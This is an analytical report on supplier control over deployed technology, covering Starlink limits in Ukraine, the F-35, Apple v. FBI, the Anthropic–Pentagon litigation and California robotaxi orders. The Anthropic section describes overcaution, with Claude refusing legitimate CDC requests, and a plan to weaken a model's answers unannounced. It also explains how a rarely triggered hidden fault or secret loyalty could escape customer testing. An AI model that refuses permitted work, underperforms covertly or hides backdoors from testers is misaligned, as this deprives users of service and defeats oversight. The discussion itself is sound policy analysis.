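Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that SpaceX's network had also begun to cut off terminals moving faster than about 70 km/h (*Restrictions on Starlink*, 2026). Special accounts exempted Ukrainian military users. The limit presumably makes it harder for Russia to fly drones with unauthorised terminals, but it also makes Ukraine's fast drones depend on the exemption.

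### Who restricted Starshield in October 2026?

On the night of October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connections in flight. They used accounts on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, that were exempt from the speed limit on ordinary terminals. Connections failed at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. At least three units reported regular failures at 75 km/h, close to that limit, which suggests that their exemption had stopped working. That explanation fits the failures at higher speeds less well.

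The restriction ruined several missions that night and hampered the drones that intercept Russian attack drones, according to h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026). By October 15 the limit had risen to 160 km/h, but fully restoring the service took longer. *Starshield systems unlocked in Ukraine after military restrictions* (Hallas, 2026) reported on October 24 that the systems were unlocked, more than a week after the first complaints.

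Everyone agrees that something restricted the service, but the people who might have ordered it blamed one another or denied involvement.

| Who gave the account | Who made the decision |
|---|---|
| Two US officials and one Western official, to Reuters | Someone in the White House, through the Pentagon |
| Unnamed sources, to Axios | Nobody in the administration |
| Elon Musk | The US military sets the limits, and the president has the final say |
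| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Not the Pentagon |
| President Trump | Not Trump |
| Unnamed sources, to the Wall Street Journal and CBS News | Musk |

Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) attributed the order to the White House. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reported both that account and the denial given to Axios. Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the decision to Musk. The Wall Street Journal's sources also blamed Musk, and some said he and Trump had spoken beforehand, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). Arhirova's *'It wasn’t me, and I don’t think it was Elon'* (2026) described the administration's messages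 as mixed.

Some of these accounts could be true together. A White House official might have asked for a limit without the president's knowledge, and Musk might have chosen to comply. But a remark by Trump is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that the government controls the limits. On October 22, Trump said of Musk, "I guess the bottom line, he put it back" (EconoTimes, *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits*, 2026). If Musk could restore the service, he had at least some authority over it. A log of who approved each change could settle the question, but nobody has published one.

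The motive is also uncertain. The United States had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Lyukov suspected a connection but didn't rule out a software fault. He pointed out that the restriction couldn't have directly hindered those attacks, because Ukraine's Starlink doesn't work over Russia. A restriction in one place can still serve as pressure over another, though, and coverage over Russia was also a matter for negotiation. President Zelensky said Ukraine had sought US approval and more than $1 billion in funding for that coverage, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

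Militarnyi reports that Germany pays for Ukraine's Starshield contract, which runs until April 2027. Paying apparently gave Germany no control over the service, since it has no part in the decision in any of the competing accounts. In *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, Khimich (2026) expects no quick end to the dispute.

### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

When the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, Europeans began to ask whether it could also switch off the F-35, the American fighter jet that many of their air forces fly or have ordered. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German maker of military sensors, told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour. The Pentagon's F-35 program office replied that there was no kill switch, and the Swiss defence ministry and Belgium's military chief also rejected the claim. No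 public evidence contradicts these denials, so the kill switch remains an allegation.

The Hensoldt spokesman also said the United States could more easily ground the jets by cutting off their mission planning. This argument is stronger because the jets' dependence on American support is well documented.

An F-35 carries mission data files, which help its computers recognise the radars and missiles it may meet. Laboratories at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida prepare the files, some with staff from the countries that fly the jet. A jet with an old file can still fly, but if an enemy introduces a new radar, the pilot may get a late or mistaken warning. Withholding a new file has much the same effect as a freeze attack, except that the supplier does it openly, and expiry dates and signature checks cannot provide the missing data.

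The F-35's software creates a similar dependence. A US official told Reuters in 2009 that no partner country would receive the source code. Without it, an air force can't fix a fault or add a weapon on its own. Israel negotiated more freedom than other buyers to install its own systems, which shows that a customer can bargain for some independence before buying.

Withholding spare parts would ground the jets more slowly. The Pentagon owns a shared global pool of F-35 parts, and GAO reported in 2023 that more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. If an air force with 50 jets lost 5% of those still flying each month because it couldn't replace parts, about 27 (50 × 0.95¹²) would still fly after a year. Mechanics could keep jets flying longer by taking parts from grounded aircraft. Iran has kept some American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States stopped supplying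 it in 1979.

Because the effect is slow, the supplier can apply pressure in small steps, reverse it, and blame a shortage. A customer waiting three months for a part may be unable to tell whether the delay comes from a political decision or an ordinary backlog.

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and openly withheld jets already built for it. Forbes reported in March 2025 that the United States had stopped helping Ukraine update the threat data for the radar jammers on its F-16 fighters. If so, the jets could still fly, but their jammers would have become less useful as Russia changed its radars.

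### Apple and the FBI

A government that doesn't control an update channel can try to compel the company that does. In December 2015, a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone. The county, which employed him and owned the phone, agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

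On February 16, 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's software that would remove the erasure feature and the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. Each guess would still take about 80 milliseconds, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

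The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. In a later filing, the Justice Department said it could have asked for Apple's source code and signing key instead, but had thought Apple would object to that even more.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. It argued that it had a valid warrant and the owner's consent, and that Apple routinely writes and signs software. Apple could do the work on its own premises, keep the software, and tie it to the phone's identifier so that it would run on no other phone. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, which the government considered a modest burden for such a large company.

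Apple replied that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company build a tool to defeat its own security. It also argued that forcing it to write and sign code violated its freedom of speech. Its main practical objection was that more orders would follow. Manhattan's district attorney said his office alone had 175 locked devices, and foreign governments could make the same demand. Apple's supporters added that people might stop installing security updates if any update could be a police tool.

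The government was right that a file tied to one phone would fail the signature check on any other. But Apple also had a good point, because once the company had written the software, it could adapt the code to another phone by changing the identifier and signing again. The limit on one file would therefore have done little to restrict later court orders. FBI director James Comey acknowledged to Congress that the outcome could guide other courts.

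On February 29, a different magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, refused to order Apple to unlock an iPhone in a drugs case. He held that the All Writs Act didn't allow such an order, but his decision didn't bind other courts. In California, the government postponed a hearing the day before, and a week later said it had got into the phone with outside help. Judge Pym withdrew her order, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could compel a signed update.

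The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that the FBI's technical staff had not explored every option before the government went to court. An outside company was already close to a solution. The FBI's claim that only Apple could help was therefore weaker than it had seemed, although the inspector general didn't find that officials had knowingly misled Congress.

Other countries have since passed laws that go further. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers require companies to remain able to assist with surveillance, including by removing encryption the companies have applied. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud data. Apple then withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users, without confirming the order.

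Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets authorities require a company to build a new capability, but they cannot make it introduce a "systemic weakness" into its products. A weakness aimed only at a particular person's device may be allowed, so an order like the FBI's, for software that runs on a single phone, might be lawful there.

A similar order could require a robotaxi company to send one suspect's car to a police station, or a robot maker to turn on a microphone. The machine would accept the change because it was properly signed.

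### Is an unused power a threat?

Manufacturers often answer these worries by pointing out that nobody has misused the power. A company that stopped one customer's machines without good reason would frighten its other customers, so it has a strong commercial motive for restraint. If the possibility of harm counted as a threat, buyers would have to treat every supplier with a maintenance channel as an enemy, and the remote connection to Yutong's buses would be as damning as the locks that researchers reported in Newag's trains.

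But as with the buses, past restraint is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis. Ukraine had used Starlink for only about seven months when coverage failed around Kherson. Ukraine's drones had flown normally under the exemption until the night in October 2026 when it apparently stopped working.

The opposing argument is that dependence on a supplier changes behaviour before the supplier uses its power. There is good evidence that it changes what governments buy. Poland pays for several satellite systems despite the cost, and its foreign minister told Reuters that in wartime "you want redundancy". Taiwan is developing its own satellite network, partly because it is concerned about Musk's business interests in China. In March 2025 the chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted helping to choose the F-35, because he could imagine the United States using the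 aircraft as leverage to demand Greenland.

Buyers can compare the cost of independence with the harm they fear. Movia estimated that European buses would cost its operators about 75 to 150 million kroner more a year. Assuming a remote shutdown would cost the region 3 billion kroner, the extra spending would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a shutdown were above 2.5% to 5%. Nobody knows the real chance, and the calculation assumes that European buses would remove the risk completely. But this comparison shows why a cautious buyer might accept a small risk from buses and still pay for a second satellite network, since not having one could lose a battle.

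Evidence that governments make concessions out of dependence is much weaker. After the 2022 outage, Ukrainian officials publicly praised Starlink, and Reuters described this as an effort to charm Musk. But the officials also had reason to be grateful, since the service had helped keep the state running. A government that gives in to an unspoken threat is unlikely to admit it, so the lack of public examples doesn't settle whether such concessions happen.

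A supplier's leverage depends largely on how quickly the customer can switch. After the October restriction, a Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control, and that everyone had known the day would come. Units that have already tested another way to fly their drones lose less when a connection fails, whoever caused it. The Pentagon, which has itself been accused of restricting Ukraine's service, feared a similar veto from one of its AI suppliers (see the next section).

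## The court record on Anthropic and the US Department of War

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) could use Claude. The Department then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive computer systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached opposite results. The lawsuits also put on record who can change or stop an AI model after a military customer has installed it.

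### Two limits and a deadline

Since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for Claude Gov customers was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department worked under those terms without treating them as a security problem. It granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

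That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked for a new contract term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

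Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to the military. Alternatively, the Department might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

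Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also barred every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no basis in statute. The Department made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws, and later that week its chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude.

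### What the Department feared

The Department's reasons come mostly from a four-page memo of March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it believed the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. He wrote that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

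Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander who needed an exception would then depend on somebody answering the phone. But Anthropic was describing permission under a contract, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that the company had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

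The government also relied on two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company did to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to it. In the second, Claude refused some prompts in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice. Still, the refusals show that safeguards meant for the public can block legitimate requests from a government agency.

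### What Anthropic can reach after delivery

Two Anthropic executives, the chief science officer and the head of public sector, described the technical arrangements in declarations to the San Francisco court. A new version of Claude reaches the Department as follows:

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Department or to a main defence contractor.
2. The Department and outside cloud companies test it. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with those of reference models and people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.
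3. The Department approves the model and starts using it.
4. The installed model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot read the Department's prompts.
5. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which replaces the old one completely after the same tests and approval.

Claude Gov also has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. The company has far more control on its own servers, as it showed in June 2026 when it disabled two models for every customer within a day.

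| Can Anthropic… | Installed version | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Change how the model behaves? | No | Yes, during training |
| Put it into use? | No | No, the Department decides |
| Switch it off? | No | No, once the Department has installed it |
| Withhold it? | No, the Department already has it | Yes, unless a contract prevents it |

This evidence comes from a company with a lot to lose, and nobody inspected a Claude Gov installation the way Ruter inspected its bus. When Lin called the facts undisputed, she meant that the government had offered nothing to contradict them. The lack of contrary evidence carries more weight here than in most lawsuits, because the Department and its contractors run the systems and could have checked. The Department had started an audit of its Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found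 any. They also relied on Anthropic's description of the testing in their own arguments.

The declarations cover only Anthropic's access. A cloud company that hosts Claude for the Department could presumably still interrupt the service, and the contractors' software around the model has its own update channels.

### A limit that only the contract enforces

Lin described the two bans as "a purely contractual limit". If an officer used Claude Gov for a banned kind of surveillance, Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means or detect the breach directly. It might learn of the breach from a contractor or a newspaper and could then complain, sue or stop supplying new versions, but the Department would already have the model's answers.

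If a refusal is trained into the weights, the model itself declines the request, even if nobody at Anthropic knows about it. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections. The record doesn't show that Anthropic trained Claude Gov to enforce the two bans, but the company could try to do so in a later version.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The technology gave the company no such veto, but the accusation is more plausible as a description of the contract, because a military that honours its agreements will not ignore a ban it has signed. Officers might hesitate over whether a partly automated drone counts as autonomous, and a contractor might refuse to take the risk. A customer that dislikes such a term can buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered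 to help the Department do so.

### The San Francisco ruling

Lin suspended the government's actions against Anthropic on March 26 and ruled mostly in the company's favour on August 27. By then the government had changed its account of the danger. On March 17 Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. In the summer, government lawyers told Lin that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivery.

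Lin therefore treated the original fear as unfounded, finding that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to models in national security systems. On the newer fear, she pointed out that the Department tests each version on the tasks it plans to use it for, and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss something Anthropic had planted. The Department also didn't dispute that it decides when to install a new model, so it could hardly claim an emergency over a version it was free not to install.

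The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that many technology suppliers could try to hide an unwanted function in an update, so the technology was no reason to single out Anthropic. The Department's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

The law in Lin's case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, dates from 2010. It concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that the definition covers hidden acts such as hacking. A supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term.

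She also found that the Department had skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that none were available. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was still negotiating with the company, although it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Two days after writing it, on March 4, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. Lin thought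 that officials who really feared sabotage would not have behaved this way.

The designation had gaps that are also hard to explain if sabotage was the main worry. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. A poisoned model could put hidden faults in that software. But programmers can read code much more easily than weights, so the exception may have been deliberate.

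Lin's ruling set aside the designation under section 3252 but left the Department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

The next day Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". His objection doesn't depend on backdoors. A military planner needs to know in advance that a tool will be available for every lawful mission, and a supplier that has ruled out some missions may later rule out others.

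### The appeals court's ruling in Washington

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company challenging an exclusion under this law must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to fight two cases at once over much the same events.

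Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from a litigation database. So the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force while Lin's order blocked the other one.

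At a hearing on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas asked about the next version of Claude and said it did not really matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the Department would need in three months, because AI by then "will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

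The court ruled for the Department on September 25 by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. They held that the Department "had ample support" for concluding that the "continued integration" of Claude into its systems was a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that Anthropic exercises control by training each new version. It took little reassurance from the company's inability to change an installed model, because the Department will soon need a replacement and only Anthropic decides how to train it. Clearinghouse summarises the opinion as leaving the Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology.

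The 2018 law is broader than the one in Lin's case. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. In everyday use, "manipulate" can mean to handle or alter something skilfully. If the word is read that way, the law might cover an AI company that trained its next model to refuse certain military tasks, even if the company believed it was right to do so.

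Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deceptive acts, which would exclude a company that states its limits openly and refuses to drop them. The rest of the list gives this reading some support, since a supplier would try to hide sabotage, malicious functions and data theft. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. The majority's best textual argument is the phrase "any person", since Congress could have copied "adversary" from the earlier law if it had meant to reach only enemies.

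### One memo, two results

| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or manipulation |
| Decisive moment of control | When the Department tests and installs a version | When Anthropic trains a version |
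| View of the Department's reasons | Unsupported, and a pretext for punishment | Amply supported |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The judges disagreed less about the technology than these results suggest. The majority's argument about new versions doesn't depend on Anthropic having access to an installed model, so it doesn't contradict Lin's main technical finding. The results differ partly because the statutes do, and a judge could consistently decide that Anthropic was not an adversary under one law but was a risk under the other.

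However, the wording of the laws does not fully explain why the two courts differed. Both cases depended largely on Michael's memo. Lin compared it with the company's declarations, the emails and the government's changing explanations, and stopped believing it. The Washington majority deferred much more to the Department's predictions about a technology that nobody fully understands.

Lin and the majority also focused on different parties' control over updates. In Moran and colleagues' terms, Anthropic is the author of each update and the Department is the operator that approves it. Lin thought the Department's power to refuse an update was enough protection, at least until the Department showed otherwise. The majority was more worried about what Anthropic could do.

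The Department could keep out a bad model by refusing the update, but it would then have to keep using the old version of Claude or move its work to another company's model. The old version would still run, much like an F-35 with old mission data, but AI improves so quickly that the delay could matter within months. The leverage Anthropic gets from controlling the next version depends on how easily the Department can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, which, if true, makes that leverage considerably weaker.

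### Can the customer's tests catch a sabotaged model?

Lin's reasoning relies heavily on the Department's tests. Testers try military tasks before approving a model, so they should notice if it has become worse at its job or often refuses those tasks, but a deliberately hidden fault is much harder to find.

If somebody trains a model to give a subtly wrong answer to one in every million realistic prompts, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. They would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance, and would also have to recognise the answer as wrong. A saboteur could make the fault harder to find by tying it to something testers are unlikely to include, such as the name of a town where no fighting has started yet. A secret loyalty could escape notice in the same way.

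So the Department has a reasonable case that testing cannot replace trust. It doesn't need to prove that Anthropic plans sabotage, just as Movia can consider buying other buses without proving that Yutong plans to stop the ones it supplied. Any supplier of a large model could hide a fault, but Anthropic had told the Department that it objected to certain lawful missions and that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A buyer who can't inspect a product may sensibly prefer a seller without such objections.

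Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without notifying the user also supports the Department's argument. The company had published the policy, so the plan was not sabotage, but it shows that a supplier may want a model to perform worse than its user expects.

Anthropic's best reply is that it refused openly. A company planning secret interference would have done better to accept the "all lawful uses" clause, keep the contract and say nothing. Signing the clause would not have made the company's next model any easier to inspect. The government's lawyers said the Department feared hidden changes "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, accepting the clause would not have removed the danger.

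Punishing an open refusal may also leave the Department knowing less about its suppliers. Other companies with doubts about a military use could keep quiet, and the Department would then install their models without knowing what the makers thought the models' limits were. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the risks of AI.

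Both arguments can be right, because distrust may justify buying from another company without justifying a national security label. The Department had ordinary ways to stop buying Claude. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the Department chose a rarely used statute instead. Government lawyers told Lin that normal procurement powers would not keep Claude out when Anthropic was a subcontractor. She replied that this problem did not appear in Michael's memo and that existing rules seemed to address it.

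### Appeals up to December 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth denied the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19, ten days after it had gone to court. The panel had accepted the Department's claim that national security required it to act immediately.

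Technology companies have an interest in the outcome too. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what might trigger it. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Department on the Washington docket.

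As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government has separately appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court in San Francisco to wait for the Washington ruling.

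Unless the full court intervenes, the Department can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its supply chain, despite Lin's decision on the other designation. A victory for Anthropic would remove the label, but the Department could still decline to buy the next version of Claude.

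## What laws and regulators say about who may order an update

US procurement law let the Department of War exclude Anthropic, but it gave the Department no say over what the company puts in its next model. Other laws apply more directly to the update channel and may require a manufacturer to send a change, make it ask permission first, or bar certain companies from maintaining the software.

### California's two-minute orders

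Police and dispatchers who wanted robotaxis off a street used to depend mostly on the company's cooperation. In California they can now give an order. The legislature created this power in 2024, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted detailed rules in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces in full, an order works like this:

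1. An emergency official tells a company that he or she wants to begin sending orders. The company has 30 business days to provide the information the official needs to do so.
2. In an emergency, the official sends a message that identifies a place and states how long the cars must stay away.
3. Within two minutes, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The order ends when the time runs out, unless an official extends it.

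The company still writes the new map boundary, signs it and sends it to the cars. The official takes over only the decision to launch it, which the fleet's operator makes in Moran and colleagues' design.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the cars' departure. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the press release announcing the rules, describes a stricter duty, under which no driverless car may enter the area and any car already inside must leave. But the regulation, *Order to Adopt*, requires only that the company "issue direction to its fleet". The company might therefore have fully complied even if one of its cars were still blocking a fire engine ten minutes later.

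An earlier, tougher draft barred driverless cars from the area until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back, as a marked-up version from the California DMV (2026) shows. Commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute, and the department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had argued that emergency officials should set the duration and extend it where necessary. Under the final rule, a street reopens to robotaxis automatically unless the order is extended. This keeps a street from staying closed because a busy dispatcher forgot about it, but it also means the street can reopen while a fire is still burning. The statute has no procedure for ending an order early.

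### How does the company know the order is real?

Many people can send these orders, because the statute defines an emergency response official broadly. The definition covers dispatchers, firefighters, ambulance crews and every peace officer listed in the relevant chapter of California's Penal Code, which includes campus police and park rangers as well as city police. Others may also qualify, since the definition "includes, but is not limited to" these groups.

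The statute doesn't specify how a company should check who sent a message. It allows any "commonly available communication methods", so a phone call or an email could qualify. The sender can identify the place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means. A company could use the 30-day set-up period to issue passwords or agree on a number to call back, but the statute doesn't require either. It also doesn't clearly excuse a company from obeying an official who skipped the set-up.

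California DMV's rules for commercial fleets require companies to meet current industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". Whether this covers a false geofencing order is debatable, because such an order goes to the company's staff or computers and not to a vehicle. Guidehouse Insights, a consultancy, has warned of a similar problem, that people could pose as emergency responders to get into robotaxis.

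Forging an order is easier when more officials can send one. Suppose 1,000 officials can send orders, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of their account. The chance that an impostor gains at least one account in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Requiring two officials to approve each order would lower the chance that an impostor could forge one only to about 26%, and it would slow down a firefighter who needs the street cleared immediately.

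It may be more practical to limit what one order can do, following Samuel and colleagues' principle that the keys most exposed to theft should have the least power. California does this in part. An official can tell cars to leave or avoid a place but cannot change how they drive, though the statute sets no maximum area or duration. A company could add its own safeguard by automatically accepting an order to close one block but phoning the dispatch centre before acting on one that covers a whole district. It would have to finish the call within two minutes and would risk its permit if it wrongly rejected a genuine order, so many companies will probably obey first and check afterwards.

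Genuine officials could also misuse the power. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, notes that past US travel bans, from riot curfews in the late 1960s to the 2013 search for the Boston Marathon bomber, took so many resources to enforce that governments often kept them short or limited. Automated cars could let governments impose a large lockdown quickly and with few resources. Goodall considers methods such as jamming the cars' wireless links, but a message to each company might now be enough for robotaxis in California.

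The main legal limit is the definition of an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned march or fireworks show doesn't meet that definition by itself. On July 4, 2026, three days after the power took effect, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around San Francisco's celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then wrote to the state's transportation secretary that California's rules don't adequately cover major incidents, "planned or not", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

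Lurie's letter also cited reports that the manual overrides, which let police and firefighters move or immobilise a car, "did not work as designed". ABC7's account doesn't mention a geofencing order, so it isn't clear whether anyone sent one that night or whether it would have helped. The statute doesn't require officials or companies to publish these orders. Companies that test driverless cars must report monthly on cars that got stuck, including whether each one blocked an emergency vehicle, but they don't have to report whether an order was in force. A public log would let outsiders spot forged or excessive orders.

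### What happens to a company that disobeys

The statute sets no fine for ignoring an order. Its only sanction is that the DMV can't renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it has a staffed emergency phone line, voice links in the cars and access to any override. The two-minute geofencing duty is in a different subdivision, so this sanction doesn't cover it. The DMV closed this gap by regulation, adding the duty to what companies must certify when they apply for permits.

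The DMV can also punish violations directly. Under the testing rules, it may limit the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person on board. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it must act immediately against an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. The company can demand a hearing, and the restriction stays in place until the company has explained how it fixed the problem. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the DMV barred Waymo from freeways in November, citing an imminent hazard.

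A restriction of this kind is an order to update the cars' rules. The company has to redraw the map or break the terms of its permit, although the DMV doesn't change the cars' software itself.

IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that California has since passed Senate Bill 1246, which allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The law will also require remote drivers and local support staff from 2028. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California State Assembly, let a city attorney or county counsel sue the company, so local governments could act without waiting for the DMV. The fine punishes obstruction, so a company that ignored an order but blocked nobody would presumably not have to pay it, and $10,000 is far less than a company with thousands of cars would lose without access to freeways.

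### Owners who must update or stop self-driving

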